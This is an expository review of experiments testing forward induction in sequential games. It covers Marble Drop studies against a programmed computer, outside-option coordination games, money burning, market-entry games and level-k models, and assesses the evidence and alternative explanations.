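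Stated beliefs can narrow down the possible explanations. If a participant gives f the same probability in both games, the foregone payoff did not affect her expectations. If she gives f a higher probability in Game 1 but still chooses c, she failed to act on her belief. Some players failed in this way in one of Healy's simultaneous games. Of the 67 players who preferred more money for themselves and reported beliefs that made the same reply best, 14 chose the other reply. When players in that role could see the opponent's move before choosing, only 1 in 30 chose against her own reported preferences. The second mover in Game 1 is between these two situations because she has seen b but still has to guess between e and f.

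A participant whose beliefs do not change may still be reasoning as the theory describes. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, shows that strong rationalizability no longer narrows predictions if players allow for a rich enough range of payoffs. Every strategy is then rational for some possible opponent, so believing in his rationality rules out nothing. If a second mover doubts that the displayed payoffs describe what her opponent wants, she can keep believing that he is rational after b and still have no reason to expect f more in Game 1 than in Game 2.

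## Choices and reports in games against a programmed computer

A rational first mover who expects a rational reply never plays b in Game 1, so Ghosh and colleagues had a computer play it. They ran two experiments at the University of Groningen, each with 50 students who knew little or no game theory. Every student played second in eight rounds of the same six games: Games 1 to 4 and the truncated versions of Games 1 and 3. Each student had to reply to b six times in each of Games 1 to 4.

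In the game, called Marble Drop, a marble fell through a series of trapdoors on a screen. The student controlled the orange trapdoors and the computer controlled the blue ones. Each bin at the bottom held orange marbles for the student and blue marbles for the computer. After 14 practice games, the students played the 48 games that determined their pay. They knew that the computer best-responded to some plan of theirs, but they did not know which plan.

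### The first experiment

The games in the first experiment had the same structure as Games 1 to 4 but different payoffs, and both theories made the same predictions for them. The table compares the two experiments' versions of Games 1 and 2, with payoffs in marbles. The last row gives the probability of f above which a student earns more on average by continuing.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
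|---|---|---|
| Computer gives up by playing b | 3 in Game 1, 2 in Game 2 | 4 in Game 1, 2 in Game 2 |
| Computer gets at e | 2 in Game 1, 3 in Game 2 | 3 in both |
| Computer gets at g or h | 0 or 4 | 1 or 6 |
| Student gets at c | 2 | 2 |
| Student gets at e | 0 | 1 |
| Student gets at g | 3 | 4 |
| Chance of f needed to continue | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the first experiment, 42 of the 50 students chose d at least as often in Game 1 as in Game 2, and 47 chose it at least as often in Game 3 as in Game 4. Both results are consistent with forward induction, but the counts include students who did not distinguish between the games, such as anyone who always continued or always stopped.

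Extensive-form rationalizability prescribes d in Game 1 and c in its truncated version, but Ghosh and colleagues found that 24 students chose d more often in the truncated game. Four chose it slightly more often in Game 1, and two chose it much more often there. If the two directions had been equally likely, a split as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur only about once in 700 experiments. For Game 3, where the theory prescribes d but allows either move in the truncated version, 12 students chose d more often in the full game (ten of them only slightly) and 17 chose it more often in the truncated one.

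Part of this reversal may come from the way Ghosh and colleagues counted. Students made a choice in all eight rounds of the truncated game but in only six rounds of Game 1, and Ghosh and colleagues do not specify whether they compared numbers of choices or proportions. A student who chose d half the time in both games would have chosen it four times in the truncated game and three times in Game 1. If they compared numbers, this could explain why so many students seemed to favor d in the truncated game. It would not explain why only two chose d much more often in Game 1, since a student who followed the theory would have chosen it six times there and never in the truncated game.

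Ghosh and colleagues therefore doubted that the students were using forward induction. They suspected that the students were responding to the size of the computer's sure payoff at e, which was 3 in Game 2 but 2 in Game 1 and its truncated version.

The students' accounts mostly support this suspicion. When Ghosh and colleagues asked how they had expected the computer to move, one student wrote that it would prefer the safe 2 or 3 marbles to a "dangerous" chance of 4. Another had compared the computer's possible winnings with her own. None of the published comments of this kind mentions the payoff the computer gave up at the start.

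One student described something like forward induction. This student noticed that the computer sometimes seemed not to expect a sensible choice at the end, and began taking a risk in those games. Forward induction requires this inference in Game 1. But the student changed approach only after the break halfway through, and reported winning "a lot more" as a result, so experience with the computer may have contributed.

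### New payoffs and larger rewards

For the second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues made everything after b identical in Games 1 and 2, and likewise in Games 3 and 4. They also removed all zero payoffs, because some students in the first experiment had considered them particularly bad.

The new payoffs also made continuing more attractive. In the first experiment's Game 1, a student who thought e and f equally likely would expect 1.5 from d and should take the sure 2, but in the second experiment she would expect 2.5 from d and should continue unless she dislikes risk. The new design therefore gives such a student a reason to choose d in both Game 1 and Game 2.

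The students' choices also had more effect on their pay in the second experiment. In the first, most of the pay was a fixed fee of 10 euros, which Ghosh and colleagues had chosen because Dutch students tend to complain about big differences in pay. Total earnings ranged only from 14.10 to 14.85 euros. The second experiment paid for one randomly selected game, and earnings could range from 3.75 to 15 euros.

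### A difference produced by a minority

In the second experiment, Ghosh and colleagues found that students chose c significantly more often in Game 2 than in Game 1 (p < 0.01) and in Game 4 than in Game 3 (p < 0.02). Their regressions allowed for differences between students. The rest of the game was now the same in each pair, so the cardinal effect suspected in the first experiment cannot explain these results.

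However, most individual students hardly distinguished between the games. In the table, a student counts as choosing c more often in one game only if the difference was at least two choices out of six.

| | More c in the second game | More c in the first game | Little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 compared with Game 2 | 14 | 5 | 31 |
| Game 3 compared with Game 4 | 10 | 0 | 40 |

These counts are compatible with the regressions, because a minority can shift the group's average, but they make the evidence for Games 1 and 2 look weaker. If a student who distinguished between these games was equally likely to shift in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 would occur about 6 per cent of the time. This calculation ignores the size of each student's shift, which the regression uses. But the regression could overstate the evidence if it allows students to differ only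 in how often they choose c overall, not in how they respond to the change of game.

The split for Games 3 and 4 is much harder to attribute to chance. But extensive-form rationalizability permits either reply in Game 4, so it does not predict how far students will move toward c there.

In Game 1, students replied to b with d about 60 per cent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues do not give this percentage, but they report that 181 of the 300 replies to b led to the student's last move. Every choice of d led to that move, because b;e is never a best response in Game 1 and so the computer could not have ended the game first.

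Students also continued often in the truncated version of Game 1, where both theories prescribe c. Only 13 of the 50 chose c in more than half of the eight rounds. Ghosh and colleagues judged from their graphs that students behaved similarly in the two games, contrary to the prediction of extensive-form rationalizability.

The computer's refusal of 4 in Game 1 therefore seems to have done little to encourage students to continue, since they continued about as readily when it had refused nothing. Perhaps many students expected f from the start, and some became less sure of it in Game 2, where a computer that had turned down only 2 could still gain by stopping at 3. Those students would then have been taking the foregone payoff into account, but this would not explain why they expected f in the truncated game.

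### Generosity, risk and the computer's aims

The students' last moves show that few of them continued in Game 1 out of generosity. Of the 181 times they reached the last turn, they chose g 179 times, which gave them 4 marbles and the computer 1. Choosing h would have given them 3 and the computer 6.

In Games 3 and 4, where g and h both give the student 4 marbles, students chose h 40 per cent of the time. Many were thus willing to help the computer when they lost nothing by it, but almost nobody would give up a marble to help it.

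Ghosh and colleagues used these choices to look for types of player. Latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of choice, sorted the students' behavior in Games 3 and 4 into three classes:

- The largest class, an estimated 46 per cent of students, tended to continue at the first choice and take g at the second.
- A further 34 per cent tended to continue at the first choice and take h, the generous option, at the second.
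- The remaining 20 per cent tended to stop at the first choice, and to take g when they did reach the second.

The analysis excluded Games 1 and 2 because hardly anyone chose h in Game 1 and nobody reached the last turn in Game 2. The classes therefore describe how students behaved in games where the theories allow a wide range of behavior. We cannot tell from them how many students used forward induction in Game 1.

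After the last game, students looked at a picture of one game and explained what each player should do at every turn. Ghosh and colleagues sorted the answers by what the students mentioned. Forty of the 50 students described themselves as taking a chance, and 39 described the computer that way. Twenty-three described the computer as cautious at some point, so at least 12 described it both ways. Twenty students gave cooperative reasons, 15 gave competitive ones and 15 gave neither.

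The students' explanations roughly matched their choices. The analysis placed 41 students in the two classes that usually continued, and 37 of them described themselves as risk-takers. Seven of the nine who usually stopped described themselves as cautious. Fifteen of the 19 students placed in the generous class gave cooperative reasons, compared with five of the other 31.

Ghosh and colleagues concluded that many students did not think the move b needed explaining. They thought the computer was taking a chance on a larger payoff, and they were willing to do the same. Ghosh and colleagues also suggested that some students read b as a first step toward cooperation, since h gives the two players the largest total payoff.

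This conclusion depends heavily on the pictured game, Game 4. The student loses nothing by playing h in that game, so the computer can get 6 without the student making a mistake. The computer gave up only 2, so the 3 at e could also explain its move. One student gave almost this explanation, saying that 2 would not be enough for a player who might get 3 or 6. Extensive-form rationalizability also treats b in Game 4 as an ordinary gamble. Ghosh and colleagues would have had to ask about Game 1 to find out whether students recognized b as a stranger move there, where the computer can reach 6 only if they choose badly.

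### What students expected the computer to do

In some rounds of both experiments, students were also asked what they expected the computer to do next. In the first experiment, they were asked this after they had made their choice, and the question was what they had thought the computer was "about to do next". This was awkward for anyone who had just chosen c, because c ended the game. In the second experiment, students were asked what the computer would do if they chose d.

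Half of the students in the second experiment answered the question before choosing, and the other half answered it after the game ended. The question could have prompted the first group to think about the computer, but Ghosh and colleagues found that both groups were equally likely to continue. The data were about 18 times more likely if the groups behaved alike than if they differed. The second group's answers are less reliable evidence of beliefs, because a student who had chosen d already knew what the computer had done.

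The most direct test of forward induction would have been to compare how often students expected f in Games 1 and 2, but Ghosh and colleagues do not report this comparison for either experiment.

Halder, Sharma and colleagues (2015), in *How do adults reason about their opponent?*, used the answers from the first experiment to check whether each student's stated belief fitted her choice. They counted 96 answers that did not fit, out of at most 900. Seven students gave 34 of these, and 13 students gave none. Most students could therefore state a belief that made sense of their choices. Since they stated it after choosing, some may have worked backward from the choice to the belief.

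### Types of player in the first experiment

Halder and colleagues also divided the students in the first experiment into types, and Ghosh and Verbrugge (2018) extended the analysis in *Studying strategies and types of players*. The types depended on whether a student chose d more often in Game 1 than in Game 2 and more often in Game 3 than in Game 4. The 24 "Expected" players fitted this pattern in both early and late rounds, the nine "Learners" fitted it only in the late rounds, and the remaining 17 students were classed as "Random".

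The label "Expected" overstates how well the choices support forward induction. As a group, even these 24 students chose c more often than d in Game 1, where extensive-form rationalizability prescribes d. They chose d more often than c in Games 3 and 4. The payoffs could explain this more simply. In the first experiment, a student had reason to continue in Game 1 only if she thought f was more than two-thirds likely, but in Game 3 it only had to be more than half likely. She also had better reason to expect f in Games 3 and 4, because the computer could benefit from h there without h being a mistake.

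The Expected players earned 14.64 euros on average, the Learners 14.46 and the Random players 14.42. Ghosh and Verbrugge take this ordering as support for their classification. At 4 cents a marble, the 22-cent gap between the Expected and Random players is about 5.5 marbles over 48 games. Higher earnings show that a student's choices suited the way the computer was programmed, but a student could make such choices by remembering which moves had paid well, without reasoning about the computer's aims.

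Ghosh and Verbrugge also classified 48 students by how they described the computer's reasoning. Five mentioned no thoughts or intentions (zero-order theory of mind), 27 described what the computer thought or wanted (first-order), and 16 described what it thought about them (second-order). Students who gave higher-order answers took longer over their first choice and earned slightly more. Average earnings were 14.46 euros in the zero-order group, 14.51 in the first-order group and 14.58 in the second-order group.

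Forward induction in Game 1 requires second-order reasoning, because the student has to conclude that the computer expects her to make a mistake. Yet the 16 students who reasoned this way were no more likely than the rest to fit the forward-induction pattern. Eight were Expected players, one was a Learner and seven were Random, so nine of the 16 fitted the pattern by the late rounds, compared with 33 of all 50 students. (Halder and colleagues give the share as 69 per cent, which does not match this later breakdown.) The second-order students' reports did differ by type, with three of the eight Expected players and none of the seven Random players mentioning that the computer made surprising choices.

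Ghosh and Verbrugge then compared the time students took in the truncated games with the times predicted by two computer models of human thinking. The first model checked all the student's own payoffs and moved toward the larger ones, while the second checked only one step ahead. Students took about 8 seconds in one truncated game and 7.5 in the other, close to the first model's predictions and about twice as long as the second model predicted.

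This makes it plausible that some students ignored the computer's payoffs. But the comparison included only students whose choices matched the first model, and it tested only two simple strategies. A student who considered only her own payoffs would treat Game 1 and Game 2 identically, since they differ only in what the computer gets. This might describe the 31 students in the second experiment who treated the two games much the same, but not the 14 who chose c more often in Game 2.

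### The same kind of game with a rational computer

Students can do much better in Marble Drop when they know how the computer chooses its moves. In *What Eye Movements Can Tell about Theory of Mind in a Strategic Game*, Meijering, van Rijn and colleagues (2012) had 23 psychology students at Groningen play against a computer. The students knew that it looked ahead and took their last choice into account. The students moved first and third, and the computer moved second, as in the truncated version of Game 1. They chose correctly about 90 per cent of the time.

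In contrast, only 13 of the 50 students in the second forward-induction experiment usually made the backward-induction choice in the truncated version of Game 1. That game has the same number of turns, so its length cannot explain the difference. Meijering and colleagues told students after each training game whether they had been correct, which may have helped. They also used shades of color as payoffs instead of numbers of marbles, so students could rank the endings but could not calculate an average or be drawn to an especially large prize.

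The instructions also differed. A student who knows that the computer will anticipate her last move can work out that it will choose e. Ghosh and colleagues told their students only that the computer best-responded to some plan. If that plan had the student choosing h at the end, the computer's best response was f. Students who continued in the truncated game may therefore have been uncertain about what the computer would do rather than unable to reason backward.

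Meijering and colleagues also tracked where the students looked. For each game, they predicted the order in which a student would look at the payoffs under two strategies. One is backward reasoning, which starts with the last choice. The other, which they call forward reasoning plus backtracking, starts at the first choice, moves forward, and goes back when a better option turns out to be out of reach. They then counted how many looks they would have to add, remove or replace to turn each predicted order into the student's actual one. The orders predicted by forward reasoning plus backtracking were significantly closer to the actual ones.

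Forward reasoning here refers to the order in which someone examines the tree, unlike forward induction, which involves interpreting a player's earlier moves. The computer had made no earlier move for the students to interpret. But the result shows that people can reach the backward-induction answer without working from the end of the game to the beginning, so a student who chooses c in the truncated version of Game 1 may not have reasoned backward.

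Eye tracking could also show whether students in Game 1 look at the payoff the computer gave up. If they never look at it, they cannot be drawing conclusions from it. Ghosh and colleagues planned an eye-tracking study after their first experiment, but their second experiment relied on choices and written answers.

Other studies suggest that many people would not look at all of their opponent's payoffs. Ghosh and colleagues cite experiments by Evans and Krueger with a very simple trust game in which players had to open windows to see the payoffs. Quite a few players opened all the windows showing their own payoffs but not all of those showing their opponent's. In Hedden and Zhang's experiment, players had to consider what their opponent thought they would do, and even after many games only about 60 per cent of their choices were correct. But de Weerd and colleagues found that people became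 better at this kind of reasoning when they negotiated repeatedly with a computer agent that used second-order reasoning.

Meijering and colleagues later modeled a simple habit that produces errors in these games. A player compares what she can get by stopping with the largest payoff that is still possible, and continues if that payoff is larger. In the second experiment's Game 1, she compares 2 with 4 and chooses d. A slightly more sophisticated player expects the computer to have the same habit, so that it compares 3 with 6 and plays f. She therefore also chooses d. Only a player who realizes that the computer may anticipate her choice of g has a reason to expect e.

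Both versions of the habit predict d in Game 1, Game 2 and the truncated game. Ghosh and colleagues report that the choices of many nine-year-olds in earlier experiments matched one of the two. Adults' choices were more consistent with attributing the habit to the opponent, or with second-order reasoning. This could explain why students continued so often in the truncated game, and why most of them treated Games 1 and 2 similarly.

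### Could feedback have taught the difference?

The results that students saw after each game in the second experiment could also have taught them to treat Games 1 and 2 differently, since continuing could earn 4 in Game 1 but always earned 1 in Game 2. Suppose a student starts by choosing d in both games and gives it up in either game once it earns her less than the 2 she could have had by stopping. She will choose d all six times in Game 1 but only once in Game 2, so in the data she will look like an almost perfect forward inducer.

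Bad results could also have led students to think harder. Modeling by Meijering and colleagues suggests that people start to reason about what an opponent thinks only after simpler reasoning has failed. Continuing always led to a disappointing result in Game 2, but never did in Game 1 if the student took g at the end. A student might therefore have worked out why she should stop in Game 2 without ever examining Game 1.

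Students had to tell the two games apart, which made this kind of learning harder. The games differed only in whether the first bin held four blue marbles or two, and Ghosh and colleagues changed the order of the games and the directions of the trapdoors from round to round. A student who learned a separate answer for each game had to notice the foregone payoff, even if she concluded nothing from it about the computer's aims.

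Most students also did not learn the difference. Thirty-one of the 50 chose c about equally often in Games 1 and 2, whereas a quick learner's rate of choosing c would have differed between the games by 5/6. Feedback is therefore an alternative explanation mainly for the choices of the 14 students who moved in the predicted direction. They are also the only students in this comparison who plausibly used forward induction.

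If feedback produced the difference, it should be absent in the first round and grow later. Ghosh and colleagues plot each student's choices by round, but their regressions combine all the rounds, and they report no test of the first round alone. Such a test would have little power, because each student made at most one choice per game in that round, and none if the computer opened with *a*.

The first experiment shows little sign of general learning. Ghosh and Verbrugge counted nine students who began to fit the forward-induction pattern in the later rounds, but they classified as Random another seven who fitted it early and then stopped. Because almost as many students moved away from the pattern as toward it, much of the movement could be chance.

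Palit's *Project Report* (2016) provides more direct evidence from sessions of the second experiment in Chennai and Kolkata. In every game, players in India chose d about as often in the first four rounds as in the last four. Palit also compared the first two rounds with the last two and found that d became less common in Game 4 and the truncated version of Game 1, though one sentence in the report names Game 1 instead of the truncated version. Players in India and the Netherlands behaved similarly in each game, so the Indian results are relevant to the Dutch students too.

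The feedback explanation predicts that d will become more common in Game 1 and less common in Game 2. Palit found neither change. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive. A student who learned from her first bad result would already have changed her behavior by the second round, so comparing blocks of two or four rounds could miss much of that change.

Programming the computer to follow b;f in both games would have avoided the problem. The instructions would still have been true, since in Game 2 b;f is a best response to d;h, just as b;e is to d;g. Continuing would then have paid 4 in both games, and anything students learned from their results would have worked against the difference that forward induction predicts.

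## Experiments in which a player first gives up a sure payoff

In the Groningen experiments, a computer made the move that no sensible first mover should make. Most other tests of forward induction use pairs of people and a different kind of game. The first mover can either take a sure payoff, which ends the game, or give it up to play a coordination game in which both players choose at the same time. If the payoff is given up, the second mover can consider what the first mover must be hoping to win.

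### A sure payoff or a coordination game

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, used a game in which the players want to coordinate but disagree about how. In effect, each player asks for a large or small share, and both get nothing if they ask for the same size. Participants saw these choices only as numbered moves.

| | Second mover asks for small | Second mover asks for large |
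|---|---|---|
| First mover asks for large | 600, 200 | 0, 0 |
| First mover asks for small | 0, 0 | 200, 600 |

The first mover could take a sure 300 instead of entering this stage. If he enters and asks for the small share, he gets at most 200, so that strategy is strictly dominated by the sure 300. A second mover who sees him enter and thinks he is rational should therefore expect him to ask for the large share. Her best reply is to ask for the small share, which gives her 200 instead of nothing. If he foresees this, he enters and gets 600. Extensive-form rationalizability follows the same steps. Round 1 removes his plan to enter and ask for the small share, round 2 removes her request for the large share, and round 3 removes the sure 300.

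This is a game of imperfect information, because the second mover sees that the first mover entered but not which share he asked for. Backward induction does not determine play in the last stage, because each player's best choice there depends on the other's. That stage has two equilibria in which the players coordinate and a third in which both randomize, asking for the large share with probability three-quarters and earning 150 each on average. The first mover should enter if he expects the equilibrium that gives him 600, and take the 300 if he expects either of the others. Each choice is part of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, and forward induction selects between them.

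Forward induction predicts entry, unlike b in Game 1. The second mover doesn't have to suppose that the first mover misjudged her, since he may have entered because he correctly foresaw her reply.

Participants played 22 periods, alternating between the two roles and meeting a new anonymous partner each time. Behavior changed significantly after the first 11 periods, and Cooper and colleagues reported only the last 11. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) reports that first movers took the sure payoff 20 per cent of the time, entered and asked for the large share 78 per cent of the time, and almost never entered and asked for the small one. Second movers asked for the small share 92 per cent of the time. The players must therefore have reached the forward-induction outcome in nearly nine of ten cases after entry. If both had randomized as in the third equilibrium,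 they would have reached it in fewer than one in five.

### When the sure payoff should not matter

Cooper and colleagues also ran the game with a sure payoff of 100. Entering and asking for the small share can then yield 200, and the randomizing equilibrium is worth 150, both more than the sure payoff. The second mover therefore cannot infer from entry which share the first mover wants. Yet Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), reviewing earlier experiments in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, report that the smaller sure payoff affected play the same way as the larger one.

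This is why Cooper and colleagues found "only limited support" for forward induction. They suggested that the sure payoff also creates a focal point, a solution that stands out for reasons other than the payoffs. Only one player has the option, and both players may take this as a cue that that player should get the large share.

Moving first can help players coordinate even when nobody has a sure payoff to give up. In another version of the game without a sure payoff, the first mover chose his share before the second mover chose hers, but she could not see his choice, so the game was strategically the same as one with simultaneous choices. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) reports that simultaneous play converged to the randomizing equilibrium, whereas players who moved in sequence coordinated on the first mover's favorite outcome. One explanation, from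 Colin Camerer, is that knowing someone has already moved feels much like having seen the move. A second mover who had seen a request for the large share would ask for the small one.

The order of moves does not always matter. Capra and colleagues tested its effect in two games that each have only one equilibrium, so players had no need of a focal point to choose between equilibria. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount, both are paid based on the lower claim, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. In equilibrium, both make the lowest possible claim. First movers did so 37 per cent of the time and second movers 15 per cent, although neither saw the other's claim. In a trust game, order made no significant difference.

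The 92 per cent in the main game therefore reflects at least two influences, and if we compared it with simultaneous play, we would attribute both to forward induction. The version with a sure payoff of 100 is a better baseline because there, too, only the first mover has an option, and he decides whether to take it before the game is played.

Loss avoidance is another possible explanation. A first mover who has given up 300 may refuse any choice certain to leave him with less, and a second mover who expects this will ask for the small share. Forward induction predicts the same choices only if the first mover entered voluntarily, whereas loss avoidance should lead to them even if the experimenter had charged him a compulsory 300. Loss avoidance could also explain the results of an auction experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, which Brandts and colleagues review. Participants bid for the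 right to play a coordination game and then coordinated on its best equilibrium. They may have inferred from the high price that the other players were aiming for that equilibrium, or they may all have avoided moves that could not earn the price back. Loss avoidance does not explain the effect of the smaller sure payoff, though, since asking for the small share could still earn more than 100.

### Burning money

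In a money-burning game, the first mover has no sure payoff to turn down, but he can publicly destroy some of his own money before the coordination game. Suppose he can burn 100 before playing Cooper and colleagues' game. The argument then takes five steps:

1. If he burns 100 and asks for the small share, he ends with at most 100. He could have guaranteed himself an average of 150 without burning anything, by asking for the large share a quarter of the time and the small share otherwise. Burning therefore makes sense only if he will ask for the large share.
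2. A second mover who sees him burn money asks for the small share.
3. Burning is now worth a certain 500 to him. If he does not burn, he must be hoping for more than 500, so he must again intend to ask for the large share.
4. A second mover who sees him keep his money also asks for the small share.
5. He gets 600 without burning anything.

Merely having the option to burn money should thus give the first mover his favorite equilibrium. The first two steps of the reasoning are no harder than the argument about the sure 300, but the remaining steps require the second mover to infer something from his choice not to burn money.

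Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that first movers burned money only about 6 per cent of the time. The full argument predicts that burning will be rare, but we would also expect this from people who dislike throwing money away and have never thought of it as a signal. A control treatment is more informative because the amount burned was zero, so the first mover only chose which of two identical coordination games to play. Capra and colleagues report that players were still significantly more likely to coordinate on the first mover's preferred equilibrium. This choice could not have revealed any intention, so the advantage must have come from going first.

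How experimenters present the game also matters. In Huck and Müller's experiment, the first mover had an advantage when participants saw the game as a tree, but not when they saw it as a table of strategies. Eliminating dominated strategies would give the same answer in both forms.

### Paying to enter a market

Brandts and colleagues designed a game in which forward induction favors the player who moves second. Two firms decide simultaneously whether to compete in a market. A firm gets 120 if it competes alone, 0 if both compete, and 60 if it stays out. Before this decision, a firm may install capacity, which lowers its payoff for staying out from 60 to 30 and leaves its other payoffs unchanged. A firm that installs capacity and then stays out gets less than the 60 it could have guaranteed itself. Its rival should therefore expect it to compete, and so the rival should stay out.

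In the simpler version, only the incumbent firm can install capacity in advance, so it should do so and win the market. In the other version, the incumbent decides first, and the potential entrant decides after seeing that choice. An entrant who then installs capacity must intend to compete. The incumbent's earlier investment is a weaker signal, because the incumbent may have mistakenly hoped that the entrant would not invest. Forward induction therefore predicts that the entrant will win the market.

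The experiment had 108 participants in Barcelona, who played one version for 25 periods with changing partners and roles. They submitted their plans in advance, including what they would do after each investment decision by the other firm.

| | Only incumbent can invest early | Both can, incumbent first |
|---|---|---|
| Forward induction's winner | Incumbent | Entrant |
| Incumbent invests early | 42% | 24% |
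| Entrant invests early | – | 19% |
| Incumbent has the market alone | 69% | 45% |
| Entrant has the market alone | 8% | 15% |

In the first version, the results fit forward induction, but even when incumbents did not invest early, they won the market alone 56 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for entrants. In the second version, which separates forward induction from a first-mover advantage, incumbents won three times as often as entrants. Brandts and colleagues attribute this to a widespread belief that the firm that moves first should have the market.

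They also found "strong evidence" that forward induction affected most participants, because early investment changed how the other firm behaved. In the second version, incumbents competed less often if the entrant had invested. The rate fell from 72 to 51 per cent among incumbents who had not invested themselves, and from 92 to 46 per cent among those who had.

Some of this response may have a simpler cause. A firm that has not invested should compete only if the chance p that its rival stays out is above one half (120p > 60), but after investing it should compete if p is above one quarter (120p > 30). A rival who notices this will expect more competition from a firm that has invested, without considering why it invested, and would expect the same if the firm had lost the 30 by accident.

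Most of the submitted plans survived the first round of elimination, but many incumbent plans did not survive the second. Incumbents almost never chose the plan that the first round removes, and entrants chose such plans only about 8 per cent of the time. Nearly half of all incumbent plans were to compete whatever the entrant did, and the second round removes these. Incumbents had little reason to abandon them with experience. Investing early and then always competing earned an average of 81.6, more than any other incumbent plan, because so many entrants gave way.

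### A fair split as a competing solution

*An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) studies a game in which forward induction conflicts with fairness. The first mover can take a sure 7 points, which leaves 4 for the second mover. If he declines, both players simultaneously propose one of two ways to divide 12 points. If both propose the unequal split, the first mover gets 9 and the second gets 3. If both propose the equal split, each gets 6. If they disagree, neither gets anything.

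If the first mover enters and proposes the equal split, he gets at most 6, less than the 7 he gave up. The second mover should therefore expect him to propose the unequal split, and she should accept her 3. But the equal split is a focal point and is also risk-dominant, meaning roughly that it is the safer choice for players who are unsure of each other. In this game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two payoffs, and 6 × 6 is more than 9 × 3. If both players expect the equal split, the first mover should take the 7. Balkenborg and Nagel call this solution backward induction, but it also requires assuming that people will play the equal split in the last stage.

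In 1989 and 1990, 154 students in Bonn played the game for 50 rounds. In each round, the sure payoff had an even chance of being unavailable, which made it possible to compare the same bargaining stage with and without it.

| In the bargaining stage | After refusing the sure 7 | No sure payoff available |
|---|---|---|
| First mover proposes the unequal split | 57% | 11% |
| Second mover proposes the unequal split | 18% | 4% |
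| Both get 6 | 38% | 86% |
| They get 9 and 3 | 13% | 1% |
| They disagree | 49% | 13% |

First movers took the 7 in 88 per cent of the rounds that offered it, and under 2 per cent of those rounds ended with the forward-induction outcome. Second movers proposed the unequal split more often after a refusal of the 7, though this difference was not significant in the first eight sessions alone. The increase was far too small to make refusing worthwhile. A first mover who aims for 9 needs the second mover to accept more than seven-ninths of the time (about 78 per cent) to do better than taking the 7. At 18 per cent, he could expect only 1.6.

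In Cooper and colleagues' game, entering was worthwhile if the second mover gave way more than half the time. The two experiments' results may therefore differ partly because the sure payoff was a different size relative to the prize.

Fairness can explain why second movers refused. Some people would rather both players get nothing than accept 3 while the other gets 9, and if more than two in nine second movers feel this way, it is not worthwhile for a first mover to enter and aim for 9. Balkenborg and Nagel cite estimates that 40 to 70 per cent of people do, from experiments in which people could reject an unequal offer. But the same theories of fairness also imply that a first mover who prefers (6, 6) to (7, 4) should enter and propose the equal split. Roughly 20 per cent of people might be expected to have that preference, but only about 5 per cent of first movers seemed to act on it.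 Balkenborg and Nagel suggest that this fairer solution takes four steps of reasoning, which is too many for most people.

A first mover with no idea what to expect would also take the 7. If he thinks the second mover is equally likely to make either proposal, entering is worth at most 4.5. Balkenborg and Nagel object that this belief would also keep people out in earlier experiments where they did enter. In Cooper and colleagues' game, however, this belief makes entering worth half of 600, the same as the sure 300, so the first mover would be indifferent.

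Learning mostly strengthened the tendency to stay out. In the first round, half of all pairs reached an outcome other than the sure payoff or, when it was unavailable, the equal split. After round 15 this share never exceeded 13.5 per cent. Second movers may also have been able to learn forward induction, since in sessions where more first movers had entered and proposed the unequal split, more second movers later planned to accept it (a rank correlation of 0.63). But they never did so often enough to make entering more profitable than the sure payoff.

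### Levels of reasoning that depend on the moves

Schipper and Zhou propose strong level-k thinking, a model in which players draw conclusions from earlier moves but reason only a limited number of steps. As in other level-k models, level-1 players usually start from the belief that every opposing strategy is equally likely. A player at a higher level believes at each turn that her opponent has the highest level below her own that could have produced the moves so far. If no lower level fits, she returns to the starting belief. This applies the best-rationalization principle to levels, whereas in the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model a player spreads her belief over all the lower levels.

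In Cooper and colleagues' game, the levels work out as follows.

| Level | First mover | Second mover, if he enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure 300, or enter and ask for large | Large |
| 2 | Sure 300 | Small |
| 3 and above | Enter and ask for large | Small |

A level-3 second mover initially expects a level-2 opponent, who would take the 300. If he enters, she concludes that he is at level 1 and wants the large share, so she asks for the small one. In an ordinary level-k model, which does not let her revise her initial belief, she remains certain that he took the 300 and is indifferent between her two replies. The strategy d;h survived ordinary rationalizability in Game 1 for the same reason.

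Small changes in payoffs can greatly change the predictions of strong level-k thinking. If the sure payoff were 310 instead of 300, a level-1 first mover would take it, and so would first movers at every higher level. A second mover who saw the first mover enter would find no level consistent with that choice, return to the starting belief, and ask for the large share. By contrast, extensive-form rationalizability would predict entry whether the sure payoff was 300, 310 or 500.

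Schipper and Zhou compared the two theories with data from three experiments. The third, by Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016), had 230 participants. First movers received no feedback about second movers' choices, which limited what they could learn. In both this experiment and Balkenborg and Nagel's, the sure payoff is large enough that strong level-k thinking with uniform starting beliefs always predicts that the first mover takes it, and that the second mover would not give way if the first mover entered. Extensive-form rationalizability predicts that the first mover enters and the second mover gives way.

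| | First mover takes sure payoff | First mover enters and aims for his best outcome | Second mover gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 20% | 78% | 92% |
| Balkenborg and Nagel | 88% | 7% | 18% |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini | 62% | 36% | 78% |

Schipper and Zhou concluded that uniform beliefs describe first movers fairly well but not second movers. They suggested that it is more natural to treat an opponent's choices as equally likely before he has moved than after. Evdokimov and Rustichini's data support this, since most first movers stayed out even though most second movers would have given way.

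Schipper and Zhou, however, report that 57 per cent of second movers gave way in Balkenborg and Nagel's experiment. That figure matches the share of *first* movers who proposed the unequal split after entering. Balkenborg and Nagel's own figure for second movers is the 18 per cent in the table, so strong level-k thinking fits both roles in their experiment. Only one of the two datasets therefore shows the contrast between roles. The equal split may be why second movers gave way so much less often in Bonn.

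Evdokimov and Rustichini also asked participants about their reasoning. First movers often understood that entering could serve as a signal, but doubted that the other player would understand it. A first mover with this doubt stays out even if his own reasoning follows forward induction perfectly, so the number of people who enter understates how many can make the inference.

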